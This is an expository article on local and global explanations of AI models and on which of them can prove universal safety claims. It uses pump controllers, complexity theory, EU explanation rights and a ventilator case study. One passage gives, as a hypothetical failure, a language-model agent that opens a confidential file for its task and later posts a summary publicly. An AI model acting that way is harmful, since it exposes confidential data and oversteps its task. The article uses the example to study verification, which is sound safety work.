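# Local and global explanations of AI models, and which of them safety claims require

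## Explaining one decision and explaining a whole model

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does. Researchers classify explanations by scope. A local explanation covers the output for one input, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant or why a filter blocked a particular message. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs in its domain, such as the rule the bank's model would apply to any applicant.

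The distinction matters for safety because developers and regulators often want to know what a model never does. A claim that a model never takes some action covers every input in a stated domain, including untested ones, whereas a local explanation starts from a single input. Researchers have fairly exact answers, at least for small and fully specified models, about whether explanations of single decisions can be combined to establish such a claim and how much computation that would take. These answers come mostly from formal explainable AI, which studies explanations with mathematical guarantees.

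### A pump controller with four inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use the simplest kind, a function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} that takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It has 2ⁿ possible inputs. This restriction keeps the mathematics short, but the main definitions also work for features that are continuous or have more than two values.

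Take the controller of an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. It reads four features:

- x1 = 1 if a prescription is present
- x2 = 1 if the dose is within the limit
- x3 = 1 if someone has switched on the override
- x4 = 1 if someone has entered the maintenance code

The output 1 means that the pump releases the drug, and 0 means that it holds the drug back. The input (1,0,0,0) therefore stands for a patient with a prescription and a dose over the limit, with no override and no maintenance code. Two engineers propose two designs:

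Controller A releases if and only if (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4).

Controller B releases if and only if x2 and (x1 or (x3 and x4)).

The safety claim is that the pump never releases the drug when x2 = 0. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs have x2 = 0, and the claim is true of a controller if it withholds the drug on all eight. It might be true of A, B, both or neither.

### Reasons for a single output

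On (1,0,0,0) controller A holds. Why? One kind of answer names some features and guarantees that, with those features as they are, nothing else could have changed the output. This is a sufficient reason. Let x be the input in question and S a set of features. Then S is a local sufficient reason for f(x) when

∀z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

In words, for every input z, if we keep the features in S at their values in x and take all other features from z, the output is still f(x). The symbol ∀ means "for every".

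For A on (1,0,0,0), the set {x2, x3} is a sufficient reason. When x2 = 0, (x1 and x2) is false whatever x1 is, and when x3 = 0, (x3 and x4) is false whatever x4 is. The guarantee therefore covers all four inputs with x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, which make up the region of the explanation. It does not cover the other four inputs with x2 = 0, which all have the override on.

A different kind of answer names features whose change would have altered the output. A set S is a contrastive reason for f(x) when

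∃z: f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x)

A set of features S is a contrastive reason for the output on x if changing only the features in S can change the output. For A on (1,0,0,0), {x2} is a contrastive reason, because a dose within the limit would have given (1,1,0,0), on which A releases.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations with a journal that lets a machine reject papers. The journal could give a sufficient reason, such as "Your paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11pt, and we reject all such papers whatever their content", or a contrastive explanation, such as "Improve the motivation, delete two formulas, and it would have gone through".

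A set S is a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside S are not a contrastive reason, since both conditions mean that no change to those features can alter the output. Because {x2, x3} is sufficient for A on (1,0,0,0), changing only the prescription and the maintenance code cannot get the drug released. Changing x2 alone does flip the output, so every sufficient reason for this decision must include x2. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls a feature that every sufficient reason includes necessary for the decision. This does not imply that x2 = 0 is enough by itself to make A hold, on this input's neighbours or anywhere else.

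Many popular tools produce feature attributions, a looser kind of local explanation that gives each input feature a score meant to show its influence on one output. An attribution for A on (1,0,0,0) might give x2 most of the weight, but the scores alone do not identify a set of inputs for which the output is guaranteed.

Sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations in the literature. A sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped is also called a prime implicant, a term from the theory of Boolean formulas.

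### Reasons that work for every input

The step from local to global is, formally, one more quantifier. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a local sufficient reason for every input:

∀x ∀z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

In words, for all inputs x and z, keeping the features in S as they are in x and taking the rest from z leaves the output at f(x). Equivalently, any two inputs that agree on S get the same output, so the classifier can ignore everything outside S.

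The only global sufficient reason for controller A is the full set of four features. A feature must be in every global sufficient reason if changing it alone flips the output on at least one input, and all four features meet this condition. A releases on (1,1,0,0) but stops releasing if either x1 or x2 drops to 0. It also releases on (0,1,1,1) but stops if either x3 or x4 drops to 0. The same four changes to the same two inputs also flip controller B's output, so the full set is B's only global sufficient reason too.

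That outcome shows how little a global sufficient reason can contain. The formulas that define A and B are complete global explanations, because one can use them to work out the output for any input. A global sufficient reason only lists the features that matter for at least one input, without showing how they combine. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) concede in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that in practice the list may include nearly all the features, which makes it less informative.

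Two other uses of the word "global" can cause confusion. Some authors call a partial assignment a global explanation when it forces one particular class. For example, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" forces release in both controllers. Bassan and colleagues call such an assignment an absolute sufficient reason, to distinguish it from their own definition, which fixes a set of features but not their values.

The other use replaces "every input" with an average, and it matters more for safety. In the 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues define a global δ-sufficient reason by drawing an input x from some distribution and finding the probability that a second random input z, which agrees with x on S, gets the same output. The set S qualifies if this probability, averaged over x, is at least δ. Suppose the dose is within the limit, so that x2 = 1 and both controllers reduce to x1 or (x3 and x4), and suppose the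 three remaining features are independent fair coin tosses. The set {x1, x3} then scores 0.875, because three of the four combinations of x1 and x3 settle the output, while in the fourth (x1 = 0, x3 = 1) the output depends on x4 and two random draws agree half the time. For inputs in that fourth combination, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss, despite the high average. The average guarantees the same for every input only if δ = 1 and the distribution gives every input some weight.

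### The smallest explanation and the one that cannot be shrunk

Every input comes with a trivial sufficient reason, the set of all its features. It guarantees the output on that input and nowhere else. Each feature that drops out of a sufficient reason doubles the number of inputs the guarantee covers, since that feature can now take either value, and this is one reason why researchers look for small ones. (They also expect people to find short explanations easier to use.)

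A sufficient reason can be small in two senses. It is cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason for the same output has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if removing any feature or group of features means the rest no longer guarantee the output. Every cardinally minimal reason is also subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason may have more features than the smallest one.

The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues has an example that fits the pump. With x2 again held at 1, the controller releases when x1 is 1 or when x3 and x4 are both 1. For the input where x1, x3 and x4 are all 1, {x1} is a sufficient reason for the release, and no non-empty set is smaller. {x3, x4} is also a sufficient reason. It has twice as many features, but neither can be removed without losing the guarantee.

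Which of the two an analyst finds can depend on the order in which features are tested. The standard procedure starts with all the features and tests them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still suffice. If it tests x1 first, it drops x1, because x3 and x4 are enough, and ends with {x3, x4}. If it tests x3 first, it drops x3 and then x4, and ends with {x1}. One pass always yields an explanation from which no more features can be dropped, but finding the smallest explanation may require searching through many sets of features.

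A single decision can have a great many minimal sufficient reasons. For example, a majority vote among an odd number n of binary features outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1. If every feature is 1, any bare majority of them is a sufficient reason for the output, and it is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed. With 21 features there are 352,716 of these sets, and the number grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n.

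Global sufficient reasons behave differently. Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has exactly one unshrinkable global sufficient reason, which is therefore also the smallest. If S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs x and z agree on the features S and T share, then a third input w can copy x on S and z on T. Since w agrees with x on S, it gets the same output as x, and since it agrees with z on T, it gets the same output as z. So x and z get the same output, which means the shared features are sufficient on their own. Two different unshrinkable sets therefore cannot coexist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient reason. The result depends on the strict definition. For the averaged version, the 2026 paper shows that the number of unshrinkable sets can again be exponential.

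### Complexity classes, read through their quantifiers

Computational complexity theory can describe how much work it takes to find or check these explanations. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes the field as the study of the resources, such as time and memory, that computational problems require. The theory sorts problems into classes. Five of them matter here, and each corresponds to a pattern of quantifiers. In the table, the controller can be any classifier that runs quickly on one input.

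| Class | Pattern | A question of this form about a controller |
|---|---|---|
| P | no quantifier needed | Does it release on this input? |
| NP | there exists | Does it release on some input with x2 = 0? |
| coNP | for every | Does it hold on every input with x2 = 0? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | there exists, such that for every | Is there a set of at most k features that forces this output, whatever the other features are? |
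| #P | how many | On how many inputs with x2 = 0 does it release? |

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem's description. Computer scientists treat P as the rough boundary of what is feasible.

For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. Anyone who suspects that a controller releases on some over-limit dose can prove it by producing that input and running the controller once. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has the short proof. Whether the safety claim holds is a coNP question, because one counterexample refutes the claim, but no single input can show that it is true. Trevisan (2002) writes in *Notes for Lecture 7* that "for all" questions do not seem to have simple, efficient proofs.

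Checking whether a given set is a contrastive reason is in NP because the formula begins with ∃. Checking a local sufficient reason is in coNP. Checking a global one is also in coNP, despite its two consecutive "for every" quantifiers, because a single pair of inputs (x, z) is still a complete counterexample. These classes are upper bounds, and for some kinds of model a shortcut puts the same question in P.

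Mixing the quantifiers does make a difference. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define Σ₂ᵖ as the class of problems of the form "there exists u such that for every v", where the final check is quick. Asking whether some sufficient reason has at most k features is a problem of this form. Checking a candidate set means confirming that it works for every setting of the other features, which is itself a coNP question. Swapping the order to "for every u there exists a v" gives the class Π₂ᵖ, which includes questions such as whether a set of features can flip the output on every input. Bassan and colleagues call such a set a global contrastive reason.

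#P is a class of a different sort because its answers are numbers. In the journal example of Barceló and colleagues, the statement that only 1 in 20 papers gets in without citing the journal rests on a count of this kind. A count also settles the corresponding yes-or-no question, since the safety claim is true exactly when the number of releases with x2 = 0 is zero. Researchers widely believe that counting is harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ, though Barceló and colleagues note that a strict comparison between numbers and yes-or-no answers needs a technical detour.

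A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for a coNP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in coNP. No one has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. Arora and Barak describe a widely held conjecture that P, NP and the levels above them are all different. They also show that if P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy of alternating quantifiers would collapse into P. Claims that an explanation is "hard" to compute depend on conjectures of this kind.

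### What worst-case hardness means for a single network

Complexity classes describe families of problems. The lecture notes *P, NP, and PH* define P with a time bound that must hold on all inputs, which is what "worst-case" means. A theorem that checking sufficient reasons for neural networks is coNP-complete is about the family of all networks of a certain type, together with all inputs and all candidate sets. It does not show that the check is hard for any particular network, input and candidate set.

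*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) illustrates this with chess. A position with a lone king against a king and two rooks is easy to judge, even if chess in general is hard. Standard chess also has a fixed board and finitely many positions, so a table could in principle store the right verdict for each. The notion of computational complexity therefore applies only to versions of chess in which the board can grow.

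The same holds for one trained network and one safety claim. The claim is either true or false, so a program that simply prints the correct answer would run instantly, but someone must first find out which answer is correct. For the pump, anybody can write out all sixteen rows. That method quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A classifier with 100 binary features has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years. Methods that exploit the network's structure can finish far sooner on many networks. But if P and NP differ, coNP-completeness rules out an algorithm that is always correct and always fast across the whole family. A verification tool that has worked on every network so far may stall on the next one, and its designers have to decide whether it should give up, settle for an approximate answer, or refuse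 networks of that type from the start.

Barceló and colleagues show that a neural network can imitate any logical formula with little overhead. Their building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes x1 + x2 − 1 outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 in all other cases, so it acts as an "and". Two such units, one for x1 and x2 and one for x3 and x4, feeding an output that fires when their sum reaches 1, make up controller A as a small neural network. Hardness proofs use the same method to turn hard logic problems into networks that are hard to analyse. Trained networks may look nothing like these encoded problems and may be easier to analyse, but a worst-case theorem can't establish whether they are. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their framework and suggest looking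 for the parameters that determine how hard a particular class of models is to interpret in practice.

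## Which safety claims concern every input

The claim that the pump never releases the drug when x2 = 0 is a universal safety claim, meaning that it concerns every input in a stated domain. Many other claims about a model's safety have a different logical form, and a claim's form determines what evidence could settle it.

### Four forms of claim

In the table, f is the model, a is the forbidden action and D is the domain of the claim.

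| Claim | In symbols | What shows it is true | What shows it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never does a on D | ∀x in D: f(x) ≠ a | An argument that covers every input in D | One input in D on which the model does a |
| The model does a with probability below p | Pr(f(x) = a) < p, for x drawn from a stated distribution | An exact calculation, or strong statistical evidence from a random sample | The same kinds of evidence, pointing the other way |
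| This decision did not use feature i | ∀v: f(x with i set to v) = f(x) | Trying every other value of i | One value of i that changes the output |
| The model can be made to do a | ∃x in D: f(x) = a | One input in D on which the model does a | An argument that covers every input in D |

"The model never does action a" and "the model can be made to do action a" are opposites if they cover the same set of inputs. A tester who gets the model to do a has therefore disproved the first claim and proved the second. Failing to provoke the action doesn't settle either claim, because an untried input might still produce it.

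The probability claim depends on the model and on how people use it. Given a dose over the limit, controller A releases the drug exactly when someone has switched on the override and entered the maintenance code. If staff do each of these 1% of the time, independently, the probability of a release is 1 in 10,000. If everyone who switches on the override also enters the code, the probability is 1 in 100, although the controller is the same. One observed release refutes the claim that the controller never releases such a dose, but it is compatible with either probability.

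The claim about a feature concerns one decision, but whether it is true depends on what counts as using the feature. On (1,0,0,0), controller A holds the drug back, and changing only x4, the maintenance code, does not alter that decision. By the test in the table, the controller therefore did not use the code. But {x2, x4} is a sufficient reason for the decision, and neither feature can be dropped from it. Under a stricter test, a feature is unused only if no such minimal reason contains it. By that test, the controller did use the maintenance code, though not the prescription. A lender that says its model did not use an applicant's age in a decision should therefore say which test it means.

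### What one violation shows, and what many safe decisions leave open

Controller A releases on (1,0,1,1), where the patient has a prescription, the dose is over the limit, the override is on and the code has been entered. That input refutes the universal claim even without an explanation, but an explanation helps an engineer find the fault. The set {x3, x4} is a sufficient reason for the release, so the override and the code together open the pump whatever the prescription and the dose. The engineer can infer that (0,0,1,1) is also a violation, and that the fault lies in the part of the rule that never checks the dose. Adding x2 to that part turns controller A into controller B.

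Now suppose an auditor sees only safe decisions. Controller A holds on the other six over-limit inputs, and each of these decisions has a correct sufficient reason that includes the excessive dose, either {x2, x3} or {x2, x4}. An auditor who read all six explanations might well conclude that an excessive dose always stops the pump. That conclusion is false even though all six explanations are correct, because each guarantees the output on its own region and the two violations lie outside all of these regions.

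With sixteen possible inputs, somebody would probably notice the gap. With 100 binary features, a million explanations that each hold only for the input explained would cover less than one in 10²⁴ of the possible inputs. Explained safe decisions can establish a universal claim only if something links them to the rest of the domain, for instance if their regions together contain every input in it. Without such a link, the claim stays open however many decisions the auditor reads. (If the auditor picked the decisions at random, the outputs do count as evidence about the probability claim, but for that purpose the explanations add nothing.)

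### When the forbidden action takes several steps

Some rules forbid sequences of actions. A hospital might require that the pump never release two doses within four hours, even though each release would be acceptable on its own. Computer scientists who verify programs express such rules as claims about whole runs of a system instead of single outputs. In their terms, a safety property is roughly a claim that something bad never happens. More exactly, any run that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the system does afterwards can undo the violation. If the pump gives a dose at noon and another at two o'clock, the log up to two o'clock is enough to refute the claim.

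Other claims are that something good will eventually happen, for example that the pump will eventually deliver every valid dose. Computer scientists call these liveness properties. No finite log can refute one, since the pump may still deliver the dose later. Adding a deadline of five minutes turns the claim into a safety property, because a valid dose still undelivered after five minutes would refute it.

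The asymmetry between refuting and proving still holds when the forbidden action is a sequence, but explanations of single decisions become less informative. A controller with no memory of earlier doses would release both doses for the same reason, that there is a prescription and the dose is within the limit. Both explanations would be correct, and neither would reveal the fault. A language model acting as an agent raises the same problem if it opens a confidential file because its task requires it, and ten steps later posts a summary on a public website. To rule out such failures, a universal claim has to cover sequences of inputs, and there are many more sequences than single inputs. A pump that reads four binary features once a minute can receive about 1.1 trillion different sequences in ten minutes.

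### Choosing the domain

A universal claim can't be checked without a stated domain, and changing the domain can make the same claim true or false. The claim is false for controller A over all inputs. If the manufacturer restricts it to normal operation, in which nobody enters the maintenance code while a patient is attached, then x4 is always 0, controller A releases only if x1 and x2 are both 1, and the claim is true. The restricted claim is useful if something enforces the restriction, such as a lock on the maintenance menu, but then the lock needs checking too. If nothing enforces it, the dangerous inputs can still occur and the claim doesn't cover them.

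Nobody can list in advance all the inputs people will send, because they depend on what users do after deployment, including users who try to defeat the safeguards. Developers can instead check a claim on every entry in a log of past inputs, which makes it a universal claim about the log. Applying it to next year's inputs requires assuming that next year's users will behave like last year's. A claim about all possible inputs needs no such assumption, but for a language model those inputs include an enormous amount of gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that such models process), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A model might violate the claim only on a string that no one would ever type, or on one that only an attacker's search program would find. Whether such a failure matters depends on who has access to the model.

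Legislators face the same choice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), the ban on supplying a system that its provider did not intend for this purpose depends on whether such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them without significant technical modification. That domain is wider than ordinary use but narrower than everything an expert could do to the model. Under the recital, it is enough for safeguards to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood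 of the output, so a provider does not have to prove that it never occurs.

### Explanations as safety evidence for a ventilator model

Engineers in safety-critical fields often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in its setting. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean reinserting it urgently, while waiting too long prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction be "timely". This is not yet a universal claim, because it specifies no forbidden output and no domain of inputs. An example of a universal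 claim would be that the network never declares a deeply sedated patient ready, provided deep sedation is defined.

As one piece of evidence, the team ranked the input features. They computed feature attributions for individual predictions and averaged them over the whole dataset, which they say can be viewed as global feature importance. The level of sedation ranked first, followed by the oxygen concentration supplied to the patient, and both fit clinical practice. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as the team expected. The ranking is useful for catching a model that has learned something clinically absurd. But because it is an average, a feature that decided the outcome for one patient in a thousand could still score near zero. The ranking therefore does not show that the model never relies on ethnicity, even within the dataset.

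The team tested robustness with counterfactuals, altered versions of an input that change the model's output. For one 78-year-old patient, the model gave a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A search program produced three altered versions of the patient with scores below 0.5, and the smallest alteration changed five features, including the ventilator mode and the result of a breathing trial. Jia and colleagues take this as showing robustness for that patient, but say that one patient is not enough to show it for the model. Even for that patient the evidence is limited, because the three counterfactuals only put an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that can flip the output. Robustness means that no smaller change can flip it, which is a "for every" claim, while each counterfactual proves only the "there exists" claim that a certain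 change can.

A local method did better at finding a possible fault. The team had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without data from patients whose tubes had to go back in within 48 hours. They picked a test patient on whom the versions disagreed. The version trained with those data had wrongly judged the patient ready to have the tube removed, and the team estimated which training cases had pushed it most towards that answer. Three of the top fifteen were patients whose tubes had to go back in, and the team went ahead with the version that excluded such patients. One test patient is weak evidence for a decision about the whole training set, but a developer looking for faults can start from a single failure.

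Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods contribute to a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own. They say their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, and that deployment would often also require clinical trials. They list formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check properties such as robustness, as one method that could complement explanations.

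### Who needs which kind of explanation

In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward advises that developers mainly need global explanations, so that they can predict when a model will misbehave and correct it, with some local ones for edge cases. End users and accident investigators need local explanations of the decisions that concern them. Ward also distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, from projects in which no accident is acceptable and predicting the model's behaviour may take priority. Only the second kind of project needs a universal claim.

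*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) bases its recommendations on people's purposes instead of their jobs. Someone who wants to challenge a prediction needs a local explanation afterwards, and a clinician deciding whether to act on a prediction needs one at the time. Global explanations may help a regulator judge whether a system is fit for its purpose before anyone uses it. These recommendations are plausible, but they rest more on professional experience than on measurement, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge in calling for empirical study. All three York publications also come from closely connected researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. A global explanation in their sense may also be an approximation or an average, which is too weak to support a claim that a system never does something.

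### The case for explaining a single decision

For some purposes people need a local explanation, and a proof about every input would not replace it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, describes a case before the EU's Court of Justice. A woman had applied for a phone contract, and an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that held her data refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other grounds. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result. To contest the rating, she had to know which of her data had affected it and whether they were correct. A guarantee that the algorithm never rejects an applicant above a certain income would not help her if the company had recorded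 her income wrongly.

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, creates a similar right for people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an explanation of how the system treats everyone else.

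It is less clear when people can start using this right. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says that the Act generally applies from August 2026 and that the July amendments didn't change that date. The amending regulation specifies 2 August and sets no separate date for Article 86. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, and the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify those systems as high-risk. On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but people may be unable to rely on it until the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market by then may remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

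BEUC hopes that individual explanations will also expose wider breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight. They can, because a single refusal based on a prohibited criterion shows that the system uses that criterion. But even if a lender gives a thousand applicants accurate and unobjectionable explanations, it has not shown that its model never discriminates.

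## When local explanations prove a claim about every input

An auditor can read correct explanations of all six safe decisions that controller A makes on over-limit doses and still be wrong about the remaining two inputs. Under certain conditions, however, local explanations do prove a universal safety claim. The argument has three premises:

1. Each explanation guarantees a safe output on every input in its region.
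2. The regions together contain every input in the domain of the claim, which makes them a cover of that domain.
3. Someone has checked the cover.

The claim follows because every input in the domain lies in one of the regions, where the output is safe. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to make the claim true, but nobody has grounds to rely on it until someone has checked that the regions cover the domain.

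A true claim always has at least one cover. The full set of features is a sufficient reason on every input, and although each of these explanations covers only one input, together they cover the domain. This cover is just a list of every input with its output, so local explanations save work only if far fewer of them are enough to cover the domain.

### Covering the over-limit doses

An auditor can build a cover step by step. She picks an input in the domain, runs the controller, explains the output if it is safe, and then picks another input outside all the regions found so far. She stops when no such input is left or when the controller releases the drug.

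She might start with (1,0,0,0) for controller B. B holds on this input, and {x2} is a sufficient reason because B never releases unless the dose is within the limit. The explanation therefore covers every input with x2 = 0. These include all eight over-limit inputs, so this one explanation proves the claim.

For controller A, the same input gives her {x2, x3}, which covers four inputs. The input (1,0,1,0) then gives her {x2, x4}, which covers two more. The remaining two, (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), are the violations. She can't extend the cover to them because they have no safe output to explain.

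An input outside the regions may still satisfy the claim. After her first step with A, four inputs were left over, and A holds on two of them. An unfinished cover proves the claim for the inputs it covers and limits how common violations can be in the rest, but somebody still has to examine the rest.

Which explanation she gets also matters. On (0,0,0,0), controller B would hold even if the dose were within the limit, because there is no prescription and no override. A program that tries to drop x2 first will succeed, and may end with {x1, x4}. That is a correct sufficient reason, and nothing more can be dropped from it, but it covers only two of the eight over-limit inputs. A program meant to build a cover should keep x2 fixed and try to drop everything else.

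The global sufficient reason cannot by itself decide the claim, because both controllers have the same one, the full set of four features, yet the claim is true of B and false of A. Bassan and colleagues prove that a global sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason for every input, but it does not record which values those features need. At best, it can expose a bad design. If x2 were missing from the set, the pump's output would not depend on the dose check, and the claim could be true only of a pump that never releases anything.

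### How far each guarantee reaches

The first premise rules out explanations without a guarantee, such as feature attributions, which cover only the input they explain. Even an explanation with a guarantee may cover fewer inputs than it seems to.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) deals with explanations that are guaranteed only for inputs within a set distance of the one explained. Suppose that distance is one changed feature. For controller A on (1,0,0,0), {x2} is then a sufficient reason, because while the dose stays over the limit, no single change to the other features releases the drug. This guarantee covers only four of the eight inputs in which the dose is over the limit. An auditor who overlooked the distance restriction would think it covered all eight and declare A safe, although switching on the override and entering the code together releases the drug.

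Regions can also be too narrow when features have many possible values. Suppose a pump reads the dose in whole millilitres from 0 to 100, with a limit of 10. A sufficient reason that fixes the dose at 12 covers no other dose, so an auditor would need 90 explanations to cover doses from 11 to 100. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) describes explanations that allow a set of values for each feature instead of just one. One such explanation could cover every dose from 11 to 100. Continuous features require these sets, because no finite number of exact values can cover a range.

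### The claim as a single sufficiency check

The domain of the pump claim, x2 = 0, fixes one feature. Whenever a domain has this form, the universal claim is the same statement as a single local explanation.

Let S be the set of fixed features and v their values, so that the domain contains every input that matches v on S. For a model with two outputs, safe and forbidden, the claim is

∀z: f(v on S, z elsewhere) = safe

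Now take any input x in the domain. The condition for S to be a sufficient reason for the output on x is the same formula with x in place of v and f(x) in place of "safe". Since x matches v on S, both formulas range over exactly the same inputs, and if f(x) is safe, they make the same statement. The claim is therefore true exactly when S is a sufficient reason for a safe output on x. (With more than two outputs, one first groups them into forbidden and not forbidden.)

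To check the claim, an engineer can run the model once on any input x in the domain. If the output is forbidden, the claim is false. If it is safe, she checks whether S is a sufficient reason for it. For the pump, x can be (1,0,0,0) and S is {x2}, which is sufficient for B but not for A. The same method works for the claim that a pump never releases anything. That claim fixes no features, so S is the empty set, which is a sufficient reason only if the output never changes.

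Some domains need several checks. For example, the domain "the dose is over the limit or there is no prescription" splits into x2 = 0 and x1 = 0, with one check for each. Other domains don't split into a manageable number of such pieces.

A universal claim may thus need only one local explanation, but somebody has to establish that the explanation is correct. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. A construction by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, shows where the difficulty comes from. They start with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a whole list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements q1, q2 and q3 to be true. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute

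1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This equals 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 if none is. If the network adds up the results for m conditions, its output reaches m exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. The claim "this network's output never reaches m" is therefore true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A program that could quickly check universal claims about any ReLU network could also quickly recognise every unsolvable 3-SAT problem, which no known algorithm can do.

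### What it costs to check a cover

Splitting the domain into many regions may not avoid this difficulty. Each explanation has to hold over a smaller region, but checking the second premise, that the regions leave no gap, can be as hard as checking the original claim.

A region such as "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0" is a list of conditions joined by "and". Joining the lists for a set of regions by "or" gives a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The regions cover the domain exactly when this formula is true for every input in it. Checking this is the DNF tautology problem, which is coNP-complete even if every region fixes only three features. This can be shown from 3-SAT by turning each clause into the region where all three of its literals are false. An assignment satisfies every clause if and only if it lies outside all of these regions, so the regions cover everything exactly when the 3-SAT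 problem has no solution. An auditor may therefore have many short, correct explanations but no quick way to tell whether together they prove the claim for every input.

Counting sometimes reveals gaps. If the domain contains a million inputs and the regions' sizes add up to 900,000, at least 100,000 inputs are missing. But a total that matches the size of the domain doesn't prove that every input is covered, because regions can overlap. Controller A's two regions contain four inputs each, which adds up to the eight in the domain, but they share two inputs and so miss two. If the regions don't overlap, they cover the domain exactly when their sizes add up to its size.

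Counting also gives a minimum size for a cover. Each binary feature that an explanation fixes, beyond those the domain already fixes, halves the share of the domain that the explanation covers. If every available explanation fixes at least 30 such features, each covers at most about one billionth of the domain, so a cover needs more than a billion explanations.

### A true claim that needs half a million explanations

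For some models the minimum is as large as it could be. One example is a model with n binary features that acts exactly when an even number of them are 1. The claim that it never acts on an input with an odd number of ones follows immediately from this description.

An auditor who relies on sufficient reasons needs far more explanations, because a sufficient reason must hold whatever values the features outside it take. If one feature is left free, flipping it turns an odd number of ones into an even number, and the model acts. The only sufficient reason for an odd input is therefore the full set of features, which covers only that input. Half of all inputs are odd, so covering them takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ explanations. That is 524,288 for 20 features and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

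The model can be a small ReLU network. Two ReLU units compute |a − b|, which is 1 when exactly one of the features a and b is 1. The network then repeats this step with the result and the next feature until it has used all 20 features, which takes 19 steps in total. The final result is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

The auditor could shrink the cover by changing what counts as an explanation. If the free features may vary only in ways that keep the number of ones odd, the empty set becomes a sufficient reason, and a single explanation covers the domain. But to confirm that explanation she must confirm the original claim, so this saves no work. She can save work by reasoning about how the model computes its output. After each step, the chain holds 1 if the features so far contain an odd number of ones, and she can prove this one step at a time without listing any inputs.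 The number of local explanations in a cover is therefore a poor guide to how hard a claim is to prove by other means.

### Verifiers that build a complete cover

Many programs that verify neural networks use a method called branch and bound. The program computes limits on the network's output over the whole domain. If the limits rule out the forbidden output, the proof is finished. Otherwise the program splits the domain in two and checks each half the same way, and it keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe or found a violation.

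Controller B works as a small network that releases when this score is at least 1:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x2 + x3 + x4 − 2)

With x2 = 0, neither bracket can rise above 0, so the score is 0 on all eight over-limit inputs, and the program needs no splits. For controller A the score is

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

With x2 = 0 the left-hand term is 0, but the other term can reach 1, so the program has to split. If it splits on x3, it finds that the four inputs with x3 = 0 are safe. It then splits the other half on x4 and finds that the two inputs with x4 = 0 are safe and that A releases on the two with x4 = 1. These three pieces don't overlap.

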